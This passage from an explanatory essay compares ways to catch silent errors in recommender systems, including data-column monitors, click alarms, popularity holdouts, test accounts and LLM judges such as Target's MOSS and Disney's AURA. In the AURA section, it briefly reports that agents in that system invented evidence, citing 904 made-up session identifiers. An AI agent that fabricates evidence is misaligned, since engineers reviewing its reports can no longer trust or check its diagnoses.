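D3 chooses columns by how often staff use them, but a model may depend heavily on a column that analysts rarely open. Outbrain, a company that recommends articles and ads on other publishers' websites, built a monitor that looks more directly at a feature's value for prediction. Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues (2023), in *Drifter*, describe how it continuously measures each live feature's coverage (the share of records in which it has a value) and its number of distinct values. It also ranks the features by how much they reveal about the outcome, such as whether a person clicks. One measure it uses for this is mutual information:

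I = Σ p(x, y) × ln(p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)))

Here x is a value of the feature, y is the outcome, and p is how often they occur, alone or together. If the feature is unrelated to clicks, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. This would expose the missing "match" feature in the earlier toy ranking. The server fills in the same number for every product, so the score falls to zero even if that number is the normal average and passes every range check.

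Škrlj and colleagues describe an important feature, worked on by several teams, that began to behave abnormally in live use. Its coverage and ranking score dropped together. The score later returned to normal, but the standard deviation stayed different, which suggested that the process behind the feature had also changed. The engineers found that simple differences between current and earlier values were enough to understand the problem. The monitor uses less than a gigabyte of memory per model, but Škrlj and colleagues report no detection delays or false-alarm rates, so it can't be compared with D3.

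Pinterest now measures feature importance by a different method. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scrambles or blanks one feature at a time, runs the live model on evaluation data, and records how much its performance changes. The system shares most of the work between features, so Pinterest can test every feature each day. Its engineers use these measurements to remove unnecessary features, not to raise alarms. They removed 48 features from a search model, 43.2% of the total, without harming its live results. The measurements are relevant to alarms too, because a monitor that gave every column equal weight would have done much of its checking on features that the model didn't need.

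Ignoring every feature with a low score would still be risky. Arun and colleagues also tested a larger set of 59 features that looked safe to remove in the offline tests, but the model without them failed in the live test. An engineer can use importance scores to decide which alerts to open first, but the lowest-ranked alert may still matter.

### The incidents that column checks miss

One objection is that column checks would miss many errors. Uber's own review found that they could have detected almost 50% of its 2022 data incidents. Supporters can reply that column checks are only one kind of data check. Uber considered other kinds of test in the same review, and comparing row counts between two tables could reveal missing rows even if every column looked normal.

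They could also cite an earlier figure from Uber, which said in 2021 that its wider data-quality platform detected around 90% of incidents across more than 2,000 datasets. That figure is hard to interpret because Uber doesn't say whether it is a share of incidents or of incident time. Uber's formula for the share detected counts the duration of incidents, and it includes missed incidents only if a user reports them. If the platform caught nine one-day incidents and missed one that lasted 45 days, it would have caught 90% of the incidents but only 17% of the incident time (9 days out of 54). Two years later, Uber wrote that users still found many data problems by hand, weeks or months after they began.

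The figure of almost 50% may also be too high for recommenders. Uber counted only data-quality incidents, but a ranking bug, a rule that has stopped working or a faulty chip can leave the input columns unchanged. If 70% of a shop's silent errors begin in its data and column checks catch half of those, they catch 35% of the total. The reviewers also knew what had gone wrong when they judged which test would have found it. In live use, some of those faults might stay within the wide limits that D3 uses to avoid false alarms.

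Some data faults would pass even with narrow limits. Suppose a faulty job gives each shopper another shopper's favourite category, so the tent buyer now appears to prefer kitchenware. The table still has the right number of rows, and the share of blanks and the category shares are unchanged, so the PSI is zero. Comparing the feature with a second calculation of it would reveal the error, provided the second calculation didn't use the same faulty job. Drifter's ranking should reveal it too, because the feature would no longer help to predict clicks, but only after shoppers have seen the wrong products and responded to them.

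## Second view: watch what users do

People who favour watching user behaviour argue that a recommender exists to help people find what they want, and that only their behaviour shows whether it does. A data check covers only what someone thought to check, but any fault that makes recommendations worse can reduce clicks, including one nobody anticipated. For example, if a faulty job gives each shopper another shopper's favourite category, every column in the data looks normal, but a shopper who wants a tent sees saucepans and stops clicking.

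*Measuring operational quality of recommendations* (2018), a talk from the fashion retailer Zalando, shows how varied these faults are. A new model may be worse than the old one, or a release may contain a bug. A team may switch to another source for the product details that its filters use, or an app may start lowercasing a case-sensitive identifier. Each fault might need its own data check, but all could lower the click rate.

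The talk also proposes that a shop record a response as unsuccessful when a customer who should have received personalised recommendations got popular items instead. The team could then set a target, such as recommendations based on the purchase in 85% of order confirmation emails. This is a good way to count fallbacks, but an email full of irrelevant personalised products would still count as a success.

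### Alerts on clicks, purchases, hides and complaints

An outcome alert compares a measure of behaviour with a forecast and goes off when the difference is too large. uVitals, the Uber monitor that tracked bookings in 2,000 cities, does this by splitting each measure into slices, testing each slice for a seasonal pattern and choosing a forecasting method to match. In one Uber example, orders in one currency were getting stuck at one stage of processing, and the measure for that slice was 20.6% below its mean. Uber puts the slice's contribution at 0.69%. If that means its share of all orders, the total changed by only about 0.14%.

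Uber also writes that it once needed three months to detect 100 issues and now needs a day or less. This describes how quickly detections accumulate, not how long each fault lasts before someone notices it. A more sensitive monitor would reach 100 sooner by catching more faults, even if it caught each one no earlier.

A shop can choose among several measures, but rarer actions give a weaker signal. The table uses the earlier example of a slice with 20,000 sessions a day, where a fault halves the click rate. The other rates are also invented.

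| Measure | Usual number a day | Number during the fault | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 500 | 16 standard deviations |
| Purchases | 200 | 100 | 7 standard deviations |
| Hides ("not interested") | 40 | 80 | 6 standard deviations |
| Complaints | 2 | 4 | 1.4 standard deviations |

These standard deviations account only for chance variation. Clicks give the strongest signal, but hides are easier to interpret because a shopper may ignore a product for many reasons but usually hides it for only one. Complaints are too rare to support an automatic alarm on a small slice, but they can describe the problem. Two customers who write that the shop keeps showing them phone chargers tell an engineer more than a falling line on a chart does.

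### Why an A/B test can miss a shared fault

Many teams already run A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to two versions of the product and measure the difference in behaviour. Outside events such as sales and news affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out, but so do the effects of faults shared by both versions.

Suppose the shop tests a new ranking model against the old one, and the new model has a click rate of 5.1% while the old one has 5.0%. Then the service that computes match goes down. Both models now rank products by popularity, and both click rates fall to 4.0%. A team that looks only at the difference between the two rates will conclude that the new model is no better than the old one, and may discard a good model without finding the fault.

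Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* explains that when an A/B test ends, everyone gets the new version, including the control group. If a fault appears a month later, the team has no unaffected group for comparison.

A permanent holdout solves both problems if its recommendations come from something much simpler than the main system. The shop could show a small random group of shoppers a plain list of popular products and track the ratio between the two click rates:

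| Situation | Personalised lists | Popularity list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.25 |
| Clicks fall by 10% for seasonal reasons | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.25 |
| A fault affects personalisation | 4.6% | 4.0% | 1.15 |
| Both happen at once | 4.14% | 3.6% | 1.15 |
| Match is missing for everyone | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.00 |

The harmless seasonal fall looks worse than the fault on a chart of the personalised click rate alone, but the ratio distinguishes them. A ratio of exactly 1.00 would also be a strong clue to the cause, because it suggests that all shoppers are getting the popularity list.

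### How large the holdout must be

The ratio is less precise than the overall click rate because it depends on a small group. Its standard error is approximately:

ratio × √((standard error₁ / rate₁)² + (standard error₂ / rate₂)²)

If the shop has a million sessions a day and the holdout gets 1% of them, the standard error for one day is 1.25 × √(0.0044² + 0.0490²), or about 0.061. A drop from 1.25 to 1.15 would take four days to reach three standard errors. With a 5% holdout, the standard error is 0.028 and one day is enough.

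Small faults take longer to detect. If clicks halve in only 2% of sessions, the ratio falls from 1.25 to about 1.24. Reaching three standard errors would take 45 days with a 5% holdout and 218 with a 1% holdout, compared with the 81 calculated earlier for the overall click rate. A 1% holdout is therefore worse than the overall click rate at finding such a fault, though still better at ruling out a seasonal cause. Slicing the holdout doesn't help, because in a slice with 20,000 sessions a day, a 1% holdout has only 200 sessions and about eight clicks.

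The constructed ratio of 1.25 is realistic for clicks. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reviews two tests on news sites that used popular articles as the baseline. At Google News, personalisation raised the click rate by 38% on average over several months. At Forbes.com, the best of 20 models raised it by 37%, from about 1% to 1.4%.

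The same tests reveal two weaknesses in the method. On Google News, popular articles occasionally got more clicks than personalised ones during certain celebrity news. An outside event can therefore lower the ratio, although the calculation above assumes such events affect both groups equally. On Forbes.com, researchers found popularity hard to beat. On a site where personalisation adds little, the ratio starts close to 1 and has almost no room to fall.

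The team's choice of which clicks to count also matters. In a later Google News test, a new method raised clicks on recommended articles by 30%, but clicks on the home page as a whole did not increase, apparently because readers clicked on the recommendations instead of other items. A shop that measures only one row could mistake a shift in clicks between rows for an overall gain or loss.

### The faults both groups share

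A popularity list is a better detector than an old copy of the recommender, because an old copy usually reads the same features as the current one. But even the simplest list depends on some of the shop's other software.

| Fault | Ratio to a popularity list | Ratio to an old copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Match goes missing | Falls | May hardly change, because both models lose it |
| A new ranking model has a bug | Falls | Falls |
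| The safety recall list fails to load | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| The app loses a tenth of all clicks | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| The bestseller table stops updating | Probably rises | Depends on how much each model uses popularity |

The last row shows that the ratio can also rise because the holdout is broken. The problems in the middle rows are harder to fix. Canva, for example, has server layers, data-processing code and fallback code around its models, and a holdout that runs through them would share their bugs. Separate software for the holdout would avoid this, but the team would then have to maintain two systems, and the second could have faults of its own.

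Twitter's holdout had similar limits. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes a control group whose members saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. They got the same content moderation as everyone else and still saw ads and personalised search results. They also saw what users with personalised feeds had chosen to share, which probably made the two groups more alike. If a ranking fault had led people to share worse posts, some of those posts would have reached the holdout too.

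Twitter also used the control group in this experiment to test its ranking models. It kept the group's data out of training and routinely tested the models' predictions on it. Because the ranking had not chosen what those users saw, the test was less likely to be biased towards content that the current model already ranked highly.

### What a holdout costs

People in the holdout get worse recommendations all year so that the company can notice when recommendations get worse for everyone else. In the shop's case, a 5% holdout loses one percentage point of clicks on 50,000 sessions, or 500 clicks a day. The fault that lowers the personalised rate from 5.0% to 4.6% loses 3,800 clicks a day. The holdout therefore makes up for the clicks it loses if it shortens such faults by a total of 48 days a year. A 1% holdout needs to shorten them by only about nine days. By this measure, either holdout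 would have been worthwhile if a fault of this size had lasted for months, but neither would be for a shop that usually finds its faults within a week.

Holdouts also take engineering work, because the team has to keep the old version of the product running, as Eppo, which sells software for experiments, points out. Eppo also advises companies without Facebook's scale to skip 1% holdouts, which are unlikely to be large enough to measure the combined effect of several launches. Both points apply less strongly to a holdout that serves as an alarm, because a popularity list is easier to maintain than a frozen recommender and the fault above has a larger effect than most launches.

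Rotating the group spreads the burden among users. According to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's main app hold back new features from 1–5% of users for six months, then release that group and choose another. Twitter instead kept the same accounts in its control group permanently. The group had been running since June 2016 and contained 1% of accounts, including nearly two million that were active each day. Huszár and colleagues used its data from as late as August 2020.

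*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the shorter tests that Netflix runs from time to time. The test covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the pre-test recommender, while the other group received every improvement that Netflix released. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%.

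These companies used their holdouts to measure or improve their products, so the results don't show how quickly a holdout would expose a fault. But the Netflix figures show how small the signal can be. A fault that cancelled two months of improvements would presumably reduce viewing days by about 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that going back to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce them by only 4%. Click rates on a row of products respond much more strongly, so they are better suited to triggering an alarm.

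### Estimating quality before feedback arrives

A team can't make any of these comparisons until users respond. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest a way to estimate a model's accuracy earlier. The team divides the training data into groups and records the model's accuracy in each. It then counts how many live cases fall into each group and averages the recorded accuracies, weighted by those counts.

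In the taxi example, the 80% accuracy for the Financial District and 50% for Midtown would come from the training data. Weighting them by today's 100 and 500 trips again gives an estimate of 55%. If the training data contained equal numbers of trips from the two areas, the team would have expected 65%, so it would learn of the likely ten-point drop before any passenger had tipped.

Broad buckets may hide differences in accuracy, but narrow ones may contain no training data, which leaves live cases in them without an estimate. More fundamentally, the method assumes that accuracy within each bucket stays the same. If passengers in both areas tip less than the model expects during a recession, the estimate is still 55% because the mix of trips hasn't changed, although the true accuracy may be far lower.

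Software faults can break the same assumption. When the job swaps shoppers' favourite categories, each category still has the same number of shoppers, so an estimate based on categories doesn't change. If match goes missing, regular customers look like new visitors, for whom the model was probably less accurate, and the estimate falls as it should. But a check on missing values would find that fault too. Reweighting is therefore most useful for judging how much a known change in the data matters, and it can't replace real feedback.

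### Slow reactions and departing users

Critics of outcome monitoring point out that behaviour can take a long time to change and may first move in the wrong direction. *Notifications* (Analytics at Meta, 2023) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Their usage fell at first but gradually recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more than before. A team that had stopped the test early would have concluded that sending fewer notifications reduces usage.

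Recommenders can also have slow effects. In a Spotify experiment, one group saw podcasts ranked by how much long-term listening they were likely to produce. In the eighth week, that group spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) warns that simple early measures might severely underestimate such effects. Early figures can also be too high, because people try a feature out of curiosity. Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* says the company's Search team has used holdbacks, which withhold a new feature from some users, to check whether an initial rise lasts.

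These examples involve deliberate changes whose benefits depend on habits. A fault that fills the tent buyer's row with saucepans affects her clicks the same day, so the delay is a stronger argument against alarms based on return visits than against alarms based on clicks.

A more serious problem arises when unhappy users leave. Suppose campers make up 10% of the shop's visitors, and a fault halves their click rate from 5% to 2.5%. The overall rate falls to 4.75%. If the campers then stop visiting, the rate returns to 5%, because recommendations still work for everyone who remains, but the shop has lost a tenth of its visitors. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes a related error, in which an algorithm looks better in an A/B test because it helps one segment of users, but its slight harm to another segment outweighs that benefit in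 the long run.

The remedy is to keep counting the people who left. If every shopper used to visit once a day, 100 shoppers produced five clicks a day. After the campers leave, the same 100 people produce 4.5, a fall of 10%. A holdout makes this easy because the shop knows whom it assigned to each group and can divide each group's clicks by the number of people assigned, whether or not they come back.

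### A fall with an outside cause

A real fall in sales can also lead engineers to look for a fault that doesn't exist. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) tells the story of YarnIt, a fictional online shop for knitters. Underwood, who led machine-learning reliability at Google, based the story on a real outage and changed the details.

On an unusually warm spring day, an engineer called Gabi receives two reports. Customers have complained for several days about "weird" search results, and the finance department has noticed a fall in revenue. No automatic alarm has gone off, so the problem looks like a typical silent error. Gabi considers a broken model, a mismatch between training and live features, and a stale model. But the model's settings haven't changed, it has trained on new data, and she finds no mismatch or serving errors.

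Gabi and a colleague then compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Customers are now searching for lighter yarn because the weather is warm, but the shop's best supplier of it has almost nothing in stock. The recommender can't offer products the shop doesn't have, so its suggestions look odd and sales fall.

A holdout would probably have saved Gabi some time. Shoppers shown a plain popularity list would have had the same trouble finding light yarn, so both groups would have bought less. That would have suggested personalisation wasn't the cause, although the ratio might have shifted a little if the missing products mattered more to one group than the other. She still wouldn't have learned about the supplier from the holdout. She found the cause by talking to five groups of colleagues and looking at what customers had searched for.

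Outcome alarms often leave the engineer to find the cause, because the same fall in clicks could have many causes. Splitting the data into groups narrows the search. uVitals, for instance, lets staff break an anomaly down by product and error type, and attaches a sample of 100 related orders.

### When engagement rises as quality falls

The hardest objection to answer is that users sometimes do more because the product has become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which is not a recommender but also ranks items for each user. The bug gave people very poor results, yet distinct searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

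People searched more because their first attempts had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Bing's managers judged long-term progress by the company's share of all searches and its revenue, so the bug looked like a great success.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the paradox by splitting the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

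An experiment's design fixes the number of users, so total searches depend on sessions per user and searches per session. More sessions per user is a good sign because satisfied people return, but more searches per session often means that people need more attempts to find an answer. Suppose a bug raises searches per session from 2.0 to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user from 10 to 9.6. Each user then makes about 22 searches instead of 20, so total searches rise even though people are coming back less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the key measure.

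Holzleitner and colleagues cite a study of a Japanese news app in which low-quality articles often attracted many clicks, but fewer people read them to the end. A fault that made a recommender favour such articles could therefore raise the click rate while making the recommendations worse. Conversely, a drop in activity can be a good sign. At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, a month-long test of partly personalised rankings led readers to scroll less, but they also clicked more and spent longer on the articles they opened.

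Averages can also mislead by falling when recommendations improve. In the Netflix test, people gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that they liked these titles a little less. An alarm on the share of positive ratings could have gone off because of an improvement.

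High engagement doesn't prove that users are satisfied, even when nothing is broken. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an experiment in which Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected for them. This is not a silent error, because the ranking worked as Twitter had designed it, but a holdout ratio based on clicks or replies would not have revealed the problem.

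Supporters of outcome monitoring can reply that these cases call for better measures, such as return visits, finished articles and products that customers keep. But the measures that are least likely to mislead are often the slowest or least sensitive, as Netflix's 0.21% shows. A shop can reduce the problem by pairing a fast measure with a slower one and setting alarms for unexpected rises as well as falls. The Bing bug raised revenue by 30%, so an alarm for sudden rises would have given an engineer a reason to look at the search results.

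## Third view: judge the recommendations themselves

Target's website once recommended diapers and oven cleaner with a six-pack of flavoured beer. Nesen and colleagues list this among the mistakes found by MOSS, Target's monitor, and anyone who saw the page could have found it too. People who favour inspecting the output argue that many bad recommendations are this easy to recognise. A shop can look for them before anyone has clicked, without guessing which table or program might fail.

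The argument is weaker for less absurd mistakes. Diapers are a poor match for beer no matter who is shopping, but a phone charger is a poor recommendation for the tent buyer only because of what she wants that day. An inspection therefore has to use some information about the shopper or look only for recommendations that would be wrong for anyone.

### Test users with fixed histories

A shop can get this knowledge by creating a test account that has bought a tent. It loads the account's home page every hour and compares the list of recommendations with earlier ones. If match is missing, the phone charger moves to first place. But prices and stock also change the list, so a test that required the same products every time would fail nearly every day.

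Metamorphic testing avoids this problem. Testers define relations that should hold between a program's inputs and outputs, then look for violations, as *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* explains. Suppose the shop adds a second test account that has bought only saucepans. The two accounts' home pages normally share three of their twelve products. If match goes missing, both accounts get the most popular products and the pages share all twelve. Nobody has to decide what a camper should see, and a delivery of new tents won't make the test fail.

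Test accounts can also reveal stale data. If the camper's account buys a saucepan on Monday and its home page still doesn't reflect the purchase on Wednesday, a refresh job has probably stopped. This works only if the purchase passes through the same logs and jobs as a real one. If an engineer writes it directly into the feature store, the account will keep getting good recommendations after the job has failed. The shop also has to keep the accounts' activity out of its training data.

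The main weakness is coverage. When the engineer renamed "camping" to "outdoor", only accounts whose favourite category was camping would have shown the fault. Rare faults also take many requests to find. If 100 accounts each load the home page six times a day, there is a 45% chance each day that at least one of them reaches a single faulty machine among a thousand.

### Rules that every list must obey

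A program can check every recommendation list for results that would be wrong for any user, such as a recalled product, a duplicate, or an adult novel beside a children's book. The check must not depend on the part of the system whose failure it is meant to catch. If the safety recall list fails to load and the checker reads the same empty list, a recalled camping stove will pass. The checker needs its own copy of the recall list and an alarm that goes off if that copy is empty.

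Other rules concern how products relate to each other. *Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021) presents RecList, a free software package for testing recommenders. Someone who buys a television may need a cable, but someone who buys a cable rarely needs a television. A program can check for this asymmetry by comparing prices. For similar items, such as two pairs of running shoes, the relation should hold in both directions.

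RecList also measures how wrong a mistake is, using the distance between the predicted and actual items. If a person's next film was *When Harry Met Sally*, RecList can distinguish a model that predicted *You've Got Mail*, which is a reasonable mistake, from one that predicted *Terminator*.

Chia and colleagues tested two models on stored data from a sportswear shop. The models had almost the same hit rate, with the right product among the top ten suggestions in 19.7% of cases for the first and 19.9% for the second. But the first model was 40% better on rare products, and the second was 200% better on the most viewed ones. A fault that makes a recommender rely on popularity could cause a similar shift while barely changing the overall hit rate. A shop could run the same checks on its live recommendations.

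### People who read samples

Rules catch only the mistakes that someone thought of in advance, so human reviewers are still useful. Spotify asks employees to read samples of podcast recommendations and rate how well they fit a listener's interests, how recent they are and how much they vary. According to *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026), the reviewers found episodes in the wrong language, old episodes, and episodes the listener had already played, all of which the standard offline metrics had missed. Once reviewers have found a type of mistake, engineers can often write a rule to catch it, such as a check that each episode is in the listener's language.

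The drawback is the time it takes. At 30 seconds per recommendation, a person would need about 15 hours to read the 1,773 pairs of products that MOSS scored in a single run, and MOSS runs six times a day.

### How Target's MOSS works

In MOSS, a large language model, called an LLM judge, does most of the reading. Every four hours, MOSS starts a run by selecting a sample of products. Products with more traffic are more likely to be selected, but a minimum weight ensures that rarely viewed ones sometimes appear. MOSS then retrieves the recommendations that Target's systems return for each sampled product.

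The judge, OpenAI's model o3, receives the title of the sampled product, the titles of the recommended products, and a description of their purpose. Target has three main types of recommendation: related items, substitutes, and bundles of products that people use together. The purpose matters because another tent is a good substitute for a tent but a poor addition to a bundle that already has one. The judge scores each recommended product from 1 to 10 and explains its scores. A score of 3 or less creates an alert.

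A low score also triggers a second prompt for the model to classify the failure as bad data, a problem with the ranking strategy, an error by the judge, or a mismatch of category, attribute or intent. The model also suggests a next step. Human reviewers then decide which alerts to investigate, and they can use a chat assistant to search the logs for patterns.

They need those patterns because there are too many alerts to investigate one by one. In the run with 1,773 pairs, 28.4% scored 3 or less, which is about 500 alerts. Six similar runs a day would produce about 3,000. A cluster of low scores in one product category is more informative than any single alert.

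MOSS doesn't use customers' histories, so it can determine that diapers don't belong with beer, but not that the tent buyer's home page should show sleeping bags. If match went missing from a personalised home page, MOSS could not detect the fault.

### What the drift check can notice

MOSS also records the average score and the alert rate for each type of recommendation after every run. It uses this history to look for sudden and gradual changes.

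| Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
| Current run against the past 7 days | Score falls by 1.5 points, or alert rate rises by 15 percentage points | Score falls by 2.5 points, or alert rate rises by 25 percentage points |
| Past 7 days against the past 30 days | Score is 1 point lower, or alert rate is 10 percentage points higher | Score is 2 points lower, or alert rate is 20 percentage points higher |

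A sudden rise of two points in the average score also triggers an alert, because a data problem is a more likely cause than a real improvement. Target's staff chose all these thresholds as starting values.

The second comparison detects only fairly steep declines. Scores from the past 7 days are 3.5 days old on average, and those from the past 30 days are 15 days old. If the score falls steadily, the gap between the two averages equals 11.5 days of decline. The gap reaches one point only if the score falls by about 2.6 points a month. A steady fall of two points over three months would produce a gap of about a quarter of a point, too small for a warning.

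The drift check can also miss faults that are narrow or old. A fault that ruins 5% of the bundles raises the alert rate for bundles by at most five percentage points. If a fault is older than MOSS, the history contains no healthy period for comparison. In both cases, reviewers would have to find the problem from the individual alerts.

### How often the judge is right

To test the judge, two experts labelled 498 pairs of products without seeing its scores, and a third settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 87 pairs (17.5%) were bad enough for an alert. The two experts agreed on 85% of the pairs. o3 agreed with each of them on about 84%, but a program that approved every pair would have matched the final labels on 82.5%.

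F1 is more useful here. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of bad pairs the method finds). The table compares o3 with Target's existing embeddings, which measure how similar two products are. It covers the 421 pairs that had embeddings (419 for the deployed prompt), and the counts were calculated from the published rates.

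| Method | Correct alerts | False alerts | Bad pairs missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with the original prompt | 58 | 43 | 19 | 0.652 |
| o3 with the deployed prompt | 45 | 40 | 32 | 0.556 |
| Target's embeddings | 49 | 58 | 28 | 0.533 |

The prompt Target deployed does worse on this test than the original. Target chose it because it produces fewer alerts, its answers are easier for software to read, and it raises fewer false alarms on related items, the most common kind of false alarm. Its advantage over the embeddings could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.458 to 0.646 for the prompt and 0.437 to 0.611 for the embeddings). It raises fewer false alerts than the embeddings but also finds slightly fewer bad pairs.

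With the original prompt, o3's largest lead over the embeddings was on substitutes, with an F1 of 0.683 against 0.419. Similarity is a poor guide there because two products can do the same job without having much else in common. But o3 loses much of this advantage with the deployed prompt. It found 63% of the bad substitutes with the original prompt and 32% with the deployed one. The sample contained only about 20 bad substitutes, so these percentages are uncertain.

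Experts also reviewed 116 alerts from the original prompt and judged 98 (84.5%) worth acting on. Only 65 met the benchmark's stricter definition of a bad pair. The others were mostly borderline cases, especially in bundles, where people can reasonably disagree about what belongs together. Because the experts reviewed only alerts, the 84.5% figure doesn't measure how many bad recommendations the judge missed. It also doesn't apply directly to the deployed prompt.

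Some false alerts may occur because the judge received only product titles, while the experts received each product's full details. A vague title can make a sensible recommendation look wrong.

### The two defects that MOSS found

MOSS has led Target's engineers to two confirmed faults. The first was the calculation error in one of Target's candidate sources. Alerts for related items clustered among rarely viewed products in a few categories, which pointed the engineers to the step that finds products with similar patterns of customer behaviour. They fixed the calculation. Nesen and colleagues argue that click and purchase rates could easily have hidden the fault because it affected so little traffic. That is plausible given dilution, but they don't report those rates for that period.

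The second fault was in the backfill, which added adult novels to the recommendations for a children's book. The judge gave books from the same series 9 or 10 points, an adult horror novel and an adult romance 1 point each, and a teenage fantasy novel 2. Since the products from the main source scored well, the problem had to be in the backfill.

Target then developed new bundling algorithms and compared them with the old ones offline, using the same 99 products. The alert rate fell from 41.6% to 9.8%, but the new algorithms also returned far fewer recommendations, 348 instead of 995. The number of bad recommendations fell from about 414 to 34, and the number that passed fell from about 581 to 314. Leaving out weak recommendations that only fill out the list is sensible, but shoppers would also see fewer good ones. The same judge that raised the alerts also scored the new algorithms, and Target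 has not yet tested their effect on sales in a live experiment.

The account doesn't include when either fault began, so the detection delays are unknown. Nesen and colleagues leave a prospective test of detection delay and false alerts to future work. MOSS could in principle expose a fault within four hours, but reviewers would then need time to spot a pattern among thousands of alerts.

### Judging a list for one person

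A model needs information about a person to judge recommendations personalised for them. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify supplied this. One prompt instructs an LLM to turn 90 days of listening into a short written profile, which might say that someone finishes episodes about space technology and prefers expert interviews to casual chat. A second prompt instructs an LLM to judge whether a recommended episode suits that profile.

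The researchers compared the judge's answers with those of 47 real users, who rated 277 recommendations. The judge's AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Its answers matched the users' on 75% of episodes, and it identified about two-thirds of the episodes that strongly conflicted with a user's tastes. In 17% of cases, it approved an episode that the user did not think was a good match. Users said they also cared about things such as the host, the tone and whether they already knew the show.

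This tendency to approve too much is common enough that *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) tells its judge to reject an item by default. Target has the opposite problem, too many alerts on borderline pairs. Whether a judge tends to approve or flag too much depends on the model, the prompt and the threshold.

Even a careful judge can't infer preferences that have left no trace in the data. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool that writes personalised research reports, rather than a consumer recommender. The tool did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges. In interviews, 21 real users were satisfied with 73% of its output but identified nine types of error that those tests had missed. LLM judges asked to predict the users' ratings did no better than always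 guessing the most common rating.

A judge can miss an error if the shopper profile it receives contains the same error. If a job swaps shoppers' favourite categories, a judge given the swapped category would approve a page of saucepans for the tent buyer, even though the purchase history would show that the page is wrong. The profile should therefore come from raw records that don't pass through the recommender's own jobs.

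### From bad sessions to proposed repairs

*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney that reads records of what people saw and did on two streaming platforms, then looks for causes in the recommender's code. It uses agents, which are language models that can call other software tools. Because the records include what people watched, AURA, unlike MOSS, works only after users have reacted.

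First, a judge labels each session good or bad. AURA then sorts the bad sessions into categories, merges overlapping categories, and samples sessions from each important category. Another agent studies the sample and suggests a cause, which a separate agent checks against the sessions. The system then reads the recommender's code and data descriptions to propose a change. Engineers review every proposal before it goes live.

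The judge marked 18,901 of 96,801 sessions as bad on one platform and 4,154 of 101,594 on the other. These rates don't show which recommender is better, because the judge's prompt was different on each platform. On both platforms, the largest category was recommendations that didn't match the viewer's preferred genres, at 48% and 46% of the bad sessions. AURA also keeps safety problems that would otherwise be too rare to report, such as unsuitable suggestions for children. The runs cost about $349 and $253, roughly a third of a cent per session, and nearly all of it was for the first judge.

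To check the judge, Kim and colleagues had three other language models review about 200 of its verdicts on each platform. At least two of the three agreed with 96.0% of the verdicts on one platform and 87.6% on the other. But language models may make the same mistakes, some of the judges and reviewers belonged to the same model family, and a human audit is still to come.

The agents also made things up. In an early run, one supplied 904 invented session identifiers as evidence, some with the names of real collections attached. AURA now removes any identifier that doesn't appear in its input, and a similar check catches proposals that refer to nonexistent files.

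The best test of a diagnosis is whether the fix works. For the genre problem, AURA proposed two changes to the ranking model. One added a feature that combines a viewer's genres with the candidate's genre. The other gave more weight to the parts of the viewing history relevant to the candidate. In offline tests, neither change improved the ranking for the 1,911 affected sessions, and the overall metrics stayed within 0.1% of the current model's.

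The diagnosis may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the repairs unsuitable. The offline test could also be misleading, since tests on past logs favour models that resemble the one that produced the logs. It is unclear whether AURA had found a silent error at all. It attributed one platform's problems to a ranking model that gives too much weight to popularity. A broken feature could cause that, but the engineers could equally have designed the model that way.

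### Bad lists that look good

Many of the faults described earlier replace personal recommendations with popular products. A judge is most likely to miss this kind of mistake because a row of bestsellers contains nothing absurd. According to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), judging items without information about the user amplifies the effect of popularity. A judge without that information might even score the bestsellers higher than the tent buyer's usual list.

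Knowing the user's history helps only if the judge notices when a recommender has ignored it. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested this on answers from AI assistants rather than on recommendations. Human annotators recognised 94.4% of the answers that should have used personal information but didn't, while the best language model tested recognised 63.9%. The models wrongly called about a quarter of these answers too personal.

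Like the shopper, the judge can't see what the page leaves out. To detect a missing sleeping bag, it would have to search the catalogue for something better, which is the recommender's task.

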